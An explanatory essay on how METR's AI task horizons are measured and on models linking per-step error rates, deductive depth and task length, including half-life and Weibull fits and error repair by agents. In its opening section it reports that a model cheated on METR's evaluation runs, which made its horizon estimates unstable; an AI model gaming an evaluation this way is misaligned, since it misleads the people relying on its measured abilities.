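In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a task horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's measurements are unreliable beyond that length. In August, its page listed no later additions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two best models on the Prolog problems, had no published horizon, so the most recent results for depth and task horizon come from different models.

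Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three time-horizon estimates, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and did not consider the figures robust. With so few long tasks, how METR scores a handful of runs can determine where a strong model's success curve crosses 50%.

Marcus points out that the suite can still measure horizons at higher success rates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces a version of METR's chart in which Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours, a length for which METR has more tasks. For the strongest models, the 80% horizon is probably the more trustworthy measurement, though it still depends on the whole fitted curve, including the part where data are scarce.

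### Objections to the tasks and the human times

The most common criticism of METR's sample is that it has too few tasks that take people between one and four hours. The best models' horizons passed through this range in 2025, but the original suite had only 14 such tasks, so solving one or two more can noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The Decoder noted the small number when it reported on Claude Opus 4.5.

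The HCAST paper also describes its tasks publicly, and many in this range are security contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could prepare a model for them by training it on similar material, even without meaning to raise its METR score, because customers want the same skills. Developers also have some incentive to raise the score. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's horizons.

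METR keeps its tasks private and, for open models, looks for a hosting service that stores no data. This makes it harder to train on the tasks themselves, but models could still be trained on similar ones. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a few changes to METR's own software that could not have been in the training data. The agents did about as well as expected, given how long outside contractors took to make the changes. This is evidence against large gains from training for METR's tasks, but the test was small and used models from early 2025 or before.

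More recent results from inside AI companies are less favourable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These horizons are far shorter than METR's. Special preparation could be one reason for the gap. Everyday work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents do worse on untidy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length.

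*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, makes a stronger version of the objection about realism. It argues that METR's results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits. In its data, AI agents succeeded less often on messier tasks, but their performance on those tasks improved about as fast as on tidier ones. Witkin's objection is therefore stronger against treating a horizon as a measure of how well AI can do real jobs than against the trend.

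He also argues that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. If they are slower than typical professionals by the same factor on every task, all horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change only if the bias varied with task length.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this distinction. It includes the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short and the doubling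 time could also be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

METR updated its suite again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the new version, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks should allow METR to measure horizons beyond 16 hours. But the January revision made a much smaller change to the tasks and still raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a doubling time calculated from both old and new values could be misleading unless METR also retests older models.

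## How small errors per step would link depth and task length

The simplest way to link reliable depth and task horizon is to assume that a model has the same small chance of error at every step. Both lengths would then double each time the error rate halved. The algebra is correct, but real models and tasks may not meet its assumptions.

### From step accuracy to length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors at different steps are independent, and it never repairs one. It then completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability p^n. To find the length at which its success rate has fallen to some level s, we set p^n equal to s and solve for n:

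n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a step accuracy of 0.99, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing just over 22. At 0.995, the lengths are about 138 and just over 44. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% almost exactly doubles both lengths, as it does whenever errors are rare, because the length at a 50% chance of success is then roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate.

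An extra half point of accuracy per step adds more to task length when accuracy is already high. Going from 0.99 to 0.995 adds 69 steps to the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, while going from 0.80 to 0.805 adds about a tenth of a step. Sinha and colleagues derive the formula for this length and show that the benefit of a fixed small improvement grows with the inverse square of the error rate.

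For any step accuracy p, the 80% length is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% length. We can therefore test the formula on a set of success rates without knowing p.

In the formula, n counts every step that must be right, so it can exceed the inference depth. The proof that Alice may board the ship, for example, has a depth of four but needs five correct inferences. The difference grows quickly in wide proofs. In Al-Negheimish and colleagues' Prolog test, the number of rules in the median program doubles every two to three levels between depths 10 and 22. Halving a model's error rate would double the number of rules it could work through but add only two or three levels to its reliable depth. Depth grows in proportion to n only if each extra level adds the same number of inferences, as in a plain chain.

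### An argument against language models and its reversal

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in 2023 to argue that language models can't become reliable. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. LeCun's slides (2023) define e as the probability that a token takes the model "outside of the set of correct answers". An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^n with p = 1 − e. He concludes that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His proposed redesign, in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), is a system that searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted results meet an objective. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

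Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that at an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700. To answer correctly 95% of the time after writing 10,000 tokens, a model would need an error rate of about one in 200,000. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before reaching a correct answer, so either errors are extremely rare or most of them aren't fatal. The second seems more plausible, because a model that writes a wrong line may notice and correct it, and such an error arguably never took it outside the set of correct answers.

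Miranda accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes errors occur at a constant rate, are independent and can't be recovered from. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that tokens differ in importance, and cites a measurement that found only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could ruin an answer, the exponent would be about an eleventh as large. Much longer answers would then be possible, though the chance of a correct answer would still fall exponentially with length.

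Some theorists still assume that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) accepts an output if it is close enough to a correct one, which allows for some mistakes. But under its measure of closeness, later tokens can never undo an earlier error.

Sinha and colleagues keep LeCun's assumptions for their derivation and reverse his conclusion. Instead of holding the error rate fixed and lengthening the answer, they ask what step accuracy a model needs for its length to keep doubling. Starting from a length of one step, the accuracy needed after t doublings is 2^(−1/2^t), which gives these values:

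| Steps at 50% success | Step accuracy needed | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | – |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 points |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 points |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 points |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
| 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 points |
| 128 | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

A test of single steps would show almost no progress across the last few rows, even though the task length doubles with each row. Anyone who judged models only by short tests would underestimate how much longer the tasks they can complete were getting.

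Each doubling of task length still requires halving the error rate, even though the gains get smaller in percentage points. The algebra does not imply that going from 1% to 0.5% is easier than going from 10% to 5%. Sinha and colleagues do not explain why error rates should halve on a regular schedule. They also do not claim that the assumptions hold for real models, and in their own experiments the models' accuracy fell from step to step. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that accuracy on repetitive tasks drops faster than exponentially.

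### A half-life in human minutes

Two months after METR first published its trend, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. He supposes that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, given no failure so far. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

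S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success. This explains how an agent can have a horizon of one day and not two, even though two days' work is just one day's work after another.

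Measuring task length in minutes is useful because nobody has to identify the steps. Ord reasons that longer tasks contain more subtasks, all of which must succeed, but his formula gives the same answer however we divide the task. An agent's chance of completing one 60-minute task equals its chance of completing all of six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks.

As in the formula for steps, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

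Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. His model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, or about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. METR measured 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers this close enough, given how noisy the measurements are. That is reasonable for a single model, but 0.25 is at the end of the range in Kwa and colleagues' data closest to his prediction, and on the original suite the ratio was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5. Noise is a less convincing explanation when all these ratios fall below the prediction. The success rates of these models fall more slowly with task length than a half-life implies.

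The difference matters most on long tasks. For GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes, the half-life model gives a 74% chance of success on a one-hour task, compared with 66% on METR's fitted curve. On an eight-hour task, the half-life model gives 9%, compared with just over 25% on METR's curve.

Ord drew half-life curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not test this formally, and he calls his results "merely suggestive". The people in METR's data did not follow a half-life curve. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting failed subtasks, or because the average combines people of different ability, since a mixture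 of half-lives declines more slowly than a single one. Tasks of unequal difficulty could flatten an agent's curve in the same way. A flatter curve is therefore compatible with a constant hazard rate on each task, though the half-life model would then give poor predictions for the whole suite.

METR's 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, but this is only weak evidence for a constant hazard rate. Ord would expect the match, since he also argues that if the hazard rate halves every seven months, horizons at every success rate double every seven months. But any success curve produces the same match if it keeps its shape and only stretches from one model to the next.

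In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord acknowledges that the match doesn't require a constant hazard rate. He then writes that dividing the hazard rate by some factor at every point multiplies every horizon by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve, but this is true only if the rate is constant. Halving the hazard rate everywhere replaces each success probability with its square root, so the new 50% horizon is the length at which the old success rate was 25%. On a half-life curve, that is twice the old horizon. On METR's flatter curve for GPT-5, it is nearly four times the old horizon, and cutting the hazard rate by about a third would be enough to double the horizon. Underlying error rates may therefore be falling more slowly than the growth in horizons suggests.

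### One error rate for both measures

To connect the two measures, suppose that a task of t minutes contains c·t dependent steps and that the agent gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of success is p^(ct), which is Ord's model with a hazard rate of roughly c(1 − p) per minute. At success rate s, the task horizon is ln(s)/(c·ln(p)). The reliable depth on a plain chain of deductions is ln(s)/ln(p). Dividing one by the other gives

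reliable depth = c × task horizon

at every success rate. If tasks contain one dependent step every two minutes, c is 0.5, and a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 has a reliable depth of 69 and a horizon of 138 minutes. Raising the accuracy to 0.995 gives a depth of 138 and a horizon of 276 minutes. Because c stays the same, the two measures share one doubling time.

This prediction is demanding. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's original suite was 54 times GPT-4's, so if GPT-4 could reliably follow a chain of three deductions, Opus 4.5 should reliably follow one of about 160 on the same test.

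Besides chain-shaped proofs, the prediction assumes the same p in both settings, a constant c, independent errors, no repair, and tasks in which every step is necessary. The two values of p don't have to be equal, though. If an agent made five times as many errors per step in programming as in deduction, the two measures would still be proportional as long as that factor stayed the same from one model to the next. They would stop being proportional if training lowered one error rate by a larger factor than the other.

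It is also unclear which p to use. The step accuracies that Chapra and colleagues fitted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a 50% length of about 53 steps on the variables task, nine on the grid and five on alliances. Given the model's horizon of 59 minutes, these lengths imply a c of anywhere from 0.08 to 0.9 dependent steps per minute. We can't determine from the horizon which value is right, because the horizon depends only on the product of c and the error rate.

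It would be a bigger problem if c changed with task length. Suppose the number of steps grew with the square root of task time, so that a task four times as long had only twice as many steps. Doubling a model's reliable depth would then quadruple its task horizon, and the horizon's doubling time would be half the depth's. The two measures would still rank models in the same order. We can't assume c is constant, because a minute of human work and a logical step are such different units.

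METR's data are hard to reconcile with independent errors at each step. If such errors caused the failures, an agent would succeed about half the time on every task near its horizon. With METR's six runs per task, it would pass all six on only about one such task in 64. But GPT-5 consistently passes or consistently fails most tasks in this range, which suggests that it fails mainly at particular tasks it can't do.

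The last two assumptions fit ScaleLogic's proofs, which each have a single derivation, better than they fit programming, where several solutions may work and an agent can fix a failed program. If all agents fixed the same share of their errors, depth and horizon would still grow together. Fixing three-quarters of errors, for example, would cut each agent's fatal error rate to a quarter and make its horizon four times as long. But if newer agents fix a larger share, as Kwa and colleagues' findings suggest, horizons would grow faster than depth.

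### Why the error rate might halve on schedule

The formulas imply that if task length doubles steadily, the error rate halves steadily, and that halving needs its own explanation. The forum post *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (Sourbut, 2026) offers one. Sourbut treats a task as a collection of subtasks drawn from a large pool, and uses the time a human would take as a rough proxy for the number of subtasks. The hazard rate is the share of the pool that an agent can't yet handle, even with tools and retries. An agent that can handle 98% of the pool has a 50% chance of completing a task with 34 subtasks.

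Here an agent fails mostly because a task happens to include something it can't do, and it would probably fail the same task again. Averaged over many tasks, success still falls as p^n, but the agent tends to either pass a given task nearly every time or fail it nearly every time. This fits GPT-5's results much better than chance slips do. It also makes the assumption of no repair less strict, because a subtask that the agent gets right on its third try still counts as a success.

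Sourbut's best guess is that the share of impossible subtasks shrinks because models are trained on more data. A model that has seen many similar subtasks is unlikely to go far wrong, and developers have increased their training data roughly exponentially. If data grow exponentially while the hazard rate falls exponentially, the hazard rate is proportional to a fixed negative power of the amount of data. Sourbut says he is uncertain about this part and admits that it doesn't easily explain why the same model succeeds more often when it reasons for longer.

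The evidence for data in particular is weak, because any input that has grown exponentially, such as spending on computing, would produce the same kind of relationship. The theory does imply that horizons should grow more slowly when the input does. Sourbut thinks that the computing power developers use for practice on checkable tasks is growing perhaps tenfold a year, and that this could drop to about fourfold as early as 2026. If computing power stands in for data and horizons now double every four months, or grow eightfold a year, this drop would lengthen the doubling time to between six and seven months.

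Sourbut's theory gives less reason than the shared formula does to expect depth and horizon to rise together. He ties the hazard rate to a particular domain and doubts that practice in software and mathematics will transfer much to distant fields such as medical discovery and robotics. Deduction is closer to software than those fields are, so some transfer is plausible. Without transfer, depth and horizon would have separate error rates and would double together only if training on deduction happened to keep pace with training on software.

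## Why the error rate is not constant in either setting

In long chains of simple steps, models make more errors per step as the chain gets longer. In METR's agent tasks, failures per minute seem to decrease as tasks get longer. Neither pattern fits the constant error rate that would link reliable deduction depth to task horizon. The agent evidence is harder to interpret because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the error rate were constant within each task.

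### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues' running sum is a good test of whether errors get more frequent, because its lookups and additions stay about equally difficult from turn to turn. The researchers tested several sizes of two open model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, and had them reply with only the total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of error-free runs fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

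A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake doesn't make every later turn wrong. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the runs went on, either because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. A model's tendency to make more errors after seeing its own earlier errors is called self-conditioning.

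Larger models handled length better, but not past errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as the researchers added more errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues whatever pattern it finds, so a history full of wrong sums leads to more wrong sums, and that larger models are better at continuing patterns.

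Self-conditioning affects reliable depth less than one might expect, because a model that has made no errors yet has none in its history to imitate. Where any error is fatal, only the effect of length can therefore make the hazard rate rise. Self-conditioning matters when a model could still succeed after an error, because it makes further errors more likely when the model needs to correct one. Such recoverable errors can occur within a long chain of thought and are very common in agents' work.

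Sinha and colleagues also searched other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They found such behavior in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which sets research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. These are rough estimates, since nobody reran the tasks with the mistakes removed.

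### Why thinking models escape the effect

Qwen3 also has a thinking mode, in which the model writes a chain of thought before each answer, a behavior trained with RL. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL may have trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the protection may come from leaving earlier turns' chains of thought out of the history, so that the model reasons about each turn afresh. The researchers read the chains of thought and found no references to earlier answers.

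Some evidence suggests that limiting the history helps. Gemma3 12B, without thinking mode, kept an accurate sum for longer when it was given only the most recent turns. This works for a running sum because the model needs to carry forward only the last total. The same limit would work poorly for a deduction that depends on a premise stated at the start.

Chain of thought alone did not stop Gemma3 models from getting worse as errors built up in their history. We can't conclude from this that RL protects Qwen3, because the Gemma3 models differed from it in two ways. They had no comparable training, and their earlier chains of thought stayed in the history because they stopped reasoning step by step without those examples. When told to check their last total before continuing, Gemma3 models did better at first but filled their context window sooner, while Qwen3's thinking models made arithmetic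 errors during the check.

### Longer chains still have higher error rates

The error rate isn't constant even for thinking models, which may ignore their past errors. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* covers five models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, which reason before answering. The tasks were to shift every letter of a string along the alphabet, add long numbers, and multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The researchers plotted accuracy against length for 19 combinations of model and task, and a constant error rate fitted far worse than the alternatives on all of them. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped steeply, reaching 50% at lengths between 7 and 344.

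The researchers also tried splitting the multiplication problems into pieces. With a constant error rate this wouldn't help, because the same number of steps would still have to go right. But the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. A step is evidently less likely to go wrong in a short string than in a long one. Because each length was a separate test, the error rate may be higher throughout a long string instead of rising towards its end, but the effect on reliable depth is the same.

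The error rate can also rise on one part of a task and not on others. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a Qwen3 model with thinking switched off keep a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it had to number the record, add two figures and report whether the record's code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never got the record number wrong, and its error rate on the addition showed no clear trend. But the hazard rate for errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

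That rise seems to come from the task getting harder rather than from fatigue. The model missed no more repeats from 5 or 40 steps back in the second half than in the first. But the second half contained most of the repeats from 150 steps back and all those from 300, and the model had many more old codes to confuse with new ones. A deduction can get harder in the same way, as the premises for a late step get further away and the number of similar statements grows.

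Serval also tested what happens after an error by changing the record number in the model's history to one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number unless Serval kept supplying the right one. Sinha and colleagues' measure would count every later step as correct, because the model added one each time. An error can therefore make the final result wrong without causing further errors.

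Not every closed-form test shows accuracy falling faster and faster. On the grid task described earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fitted step accuracy implied that it would get about 3% of answers right at depth 50. It got 10% right, though some of those may have been lucky guesses.

### A failure rate that falls with task length

To describe a hazard rate that changes, statisticians often use the Weibull curve:

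S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

For an agent, S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The parameter λ sets the scale, so halving it doubles the horizon at every success rate. The shape parameter k determines how the hazard rate changes as tasks get longer. The hazard rate is constant when k is 1, which gives Ord's half-life model. Each time the task length doubles, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter if k is 0.6 and doubles if k is 2. Judging by how steeply accuracy falls, the 19 curves for repetitive tasks correspond to a k of roughly 1.3 to 3.1.

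In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites the same analysis for a range of 0.6 to 0.9 among leading models. Newer models had a lower λ but a similar k, so they were less likely to fail at any task length, but their hazard rate declined in much the same way over the course of a task.

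Ord, who had treated a constant hazard rate as the default, accepted the result in February because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have changed his mind, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He now thinks that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted much the same tasks. Any quirk of the suite would push every k in the same direction. The shape also depends on how researchers fit the curve. METR's published horizons for GPT-5 on the original suite imply a β of about 0.81, but Zhao got 1.11 by fitting METR's type of curve to that suite. When β is above 1, the hazard rate rises before it falls. Zhao found a β above 1 for 15 of 32 models on the original suite, but for only one of 20 on the January 2026 suite.

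If the Weibull fits are right, k makes a large difference to what an agent can do away from its 50% horizon:

| k | Success on tasks a tenth as long as the horizon | Success on tasks four times as long | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard rate) | 93% | 6% | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 9% | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 20% | 0.15 |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 31% | 0.05 |

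The 80% figures come from solving the Weibull formula for t at each success rate, which makes the 80% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5)^(1/k) times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of 97 minutes if k is 1 but only 45 minutes if k is 0.6. At the same 50% horizon, an agent with a lower k is therefore more likely to complete very long tasks but less reliable on short ones.

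GPT-5's ratio on the original suite was 0.18, close to the value for a k of 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.09, which would require a k of about 0.48, so Ord had expected it to have a lower, more human k. Hamilton's fit instead gave it a k similar to other agents' and a λ similar to people's. Ord finds this puzzling and tentatively attributes it to noise. Nguyen and Fithian's results offer some support for that explanation, because on 11 of their 12 measures METR's type of curve predicted new results better when all the models shared one slope than when each had its own. Differences in shape between individual models are probably too noisy to interpret.

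### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead. They agree near the middle, where most of the information is, but differ widely on very short and very long tasks. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives, the difference between 30 seconds and ten minutes. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he thinks the main lesson is that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

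The size of the gap depends on how we align the two curves. If we match them at both the 50% and 80% horizons, with a k of 0.6, their 99% horizons differ only about twofold. An agent with a five-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of 16 seconds on the Weibull curve and 34 seconds on METR's. With a constant hazard rate, it would be over four minutes.

More data on long tasks would do little to settle this. At a 99% success rate, a hundred runs produce one failure on average, and a single badly written task could also produce one. METR's tasks of under a minute are also single steps, so they may not show how reliably an agent handles the first seconds of a longer job.

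### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

The falling hazard rate implied by a k below 1 comes from comparing different tasks. METR's horizon data record whether an agent passed but not when it went wrong, and they never include the same task at two lengths. A k below 1 therefore does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, perhaps because they repair their mistakes.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 easy tasks, with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, and 1,000 hard tasks, with a 10% chance. The average error rate at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, about 818 of the easy runs and 122 of the hard ones are free of errors, and the average error rate among them is about 2.2%. The average fell because most of the hard runs had already failed, not because any task became safer or the agent repaired its errors.

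Zhao notes that Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. If tasks differ only by a constant factor in difficulty, a measured k of 0.6 is compatible with any k from 0.6 upwards within each task, including values above 1, where the hazard rate rises. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and fitted a single Weibull curve, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the typical value Ord gives for agents.

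A mixture of constant hazard rates can produce a k below 1 but never above it. Mixing can therefore explain the shallow curves for agents but not the steep curves for long, repetitive tasks, so only the steep curves are evidence against a constant error rate.

METR's data contain a strong mixture of tasks that are easy and hard for a given agent, beyond what task length predicts. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same agent repeated the same task, 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures. If the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes people, the figure would be about 60%. They also found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Because success barely drops over that range, the hazard rate per minute looks close to zero, but this doesn't suggest that agents become more careful after two minutes.

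### What repeated runs can show

Zhao uses repeated runs to separate changes in the hazard rate within a task from the effect of the mixture. If the hazard rate on a task is constant, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as hard as succeeding once at a 60-minute task of the same kind. If the hazard rate falls during a task, failure is less likely in the second half-hour than in a new 30-minute run, so a single task would have to be longer than 60 minutes to be as hard as the two runs. If the hazard rate rises, the single task would have to be shorter than 60 minutes.

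On the January 2026 suite, Claude Opus 4.5 was about as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a task as to succeed once at a task 1.28 times as long (95% interval 1.16 to 1.47). A constant error rate would make that ratio 2. The measured ratio corresponds to a k of about 2.8 within tasks. Zhao found no model whose repeated runs showed a falling hazard rate, but describes this as a failure to detect one rather than evidence against one.

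The evidence that the hazard rate rises is mixed. In the main analysis, Zhao found a rising rate for all five of the strongest models on the original suite and for nine of ten on the newer one. When Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, none of the ten models on the newer suite showed a rising rate. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length and that repeated runs are independent. The preprint is recent, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, so the result needs an independent check.

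A simpler interpretation is also possible, that agents can't do some of the tasks, without becoming more error-prone as they work. An agent that always passed some tasks and always failed others would pass both of two runs as often as it passed one, and Zhao's method would give it an extremely high k. Repeated runs agree so often that this probably explains a good part of the result. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several points, which would show whether errors are more likely in the later parts.

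### What this does to a forecast

Forecasting one measure from the other requires knowing how far each grows when errors become rarer. If every hazard rate in a setting halves, the length a model can manage grows by a factor of 2^(1/k), where k describes a single chain or task and not the mixture. For a chain of deductions with a k of 2, which is within the range for repetitive tasks, reliable depth would grow by only 41%. For agents, the answer depends on the unsettled question of what happens during a task:

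| Hazard rate within an agent's task | Growth in horizon when hazard rates halve | Doubling time for depth if horizons double every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 3.2 times | 13 months |
| Constant, with easy and hard tasks mixed | 2 times | 8 months |
| Rises (k = 2.8) | 1.3 times | 3 months |

The last column assumes that hazard rates fall equally fast in both settings, and the k of 2 is only an illustration. Still, depth could grow slowly, or even faster than the horizons, for the same growth in horizons. All three rows are compatible with a shallow success curve, so we can't use METR's fitted curves to choose among them.

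A forecast calibrated at one success rate would also be wrong at others, whatever the cause of the curves' shapes. With a k of 2, the 80% depth is 0.57 of the 50% depth. If the success curve for agents has a k of 0.6, their 80% horizon is 0.15 of their 50% horizon. Applying a depth-to-minutes conversion from the 50% level at 80% would then overestimate the task horizon almost fourfold.

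## How agents recover from mistakes that end a deduction

In tests on ordinary computer and web tasks, AI agents repaired about half of their own errors without help. The formulas for task length treat nearly every error as fatal, which fits proofs better than agents' tasks. Repair can make task horizons grow faster than reliable deductive depth. How much faster depends on how often agents repair errors in their tasks and how often models repair errors in a deduction.

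### One error in each setting

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example of an uncorrected error leading to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, was given a logic puzzle with a false step inserted. The puzzle asked for the order of some objects in a row, and the false step claimed that because A is left of B and B is left of C, A must be to the right of C. The model then gave the order as C, A, B and chose the matching answer, although this order puts B to the right of C and so contradicts a premise in the inserted step. No outside signal pointed to the contradiction, and the model didn't check for contradictions. The paper also describes cases in which a model ignores or corrects an inserted error.

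*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field while looking for flights on Delta's website. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the site and resumed the search. The agent could see what had happened in the browser, so it did not have to find the mistake by rechecking its own reasoning.

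An agent can notice a mistake and still fail to fix it. Kwa and colleagues describe runs on a task to debug a small Python program. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, put a backslash in the wrong place and never corrected it, despite many attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made errors at first, including misplaced code, bad indentation and duplicated functions. After several failed edits, it rewrote the whole file and got it right.

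### Adding repair to the compounding model

Let e be the raw error rate per step and r the recovery rate, the share of errors that an agent later repairs without outside help. If a repaired error does no lasting harm and an unrepaired one is fatal, the effective error rate is (1 − r)e. The number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time is then

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − (1 − r)e)

With a raw error rate of 1%, this gives:

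| Recovery rate r | Effective error rate | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 69 |
| 0.19 | 0.81% | 85 |
| 0.50 | 0.50% | 138 |
| 0.517 | 0.48% | 143 |
| 0.75 | 0.25% | 277 |
| 0.90 | 0.10% | 693 |

Halving the share of errors that the agent fails to repair doubles the length. For example, raising r from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the length even if step accuracy doesn't change. As with step accuracy, the same percentage-point improvement adds more steps when the agent is already good at repair. Raising r from 0 to 0.19 adds only 16 steps, but raising it from 0.75 to 0.90 adds more than 400.

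Repair could therefore give task horizons and deductive depth different doubling times. Suppose the raw error rate and the share of errors that agents leave unrepaired each halve every eight months. Horizons would then double every four months. If models repaired nothing in closed-form deductions, their reliable depth on a plain chain would double only every eight months.

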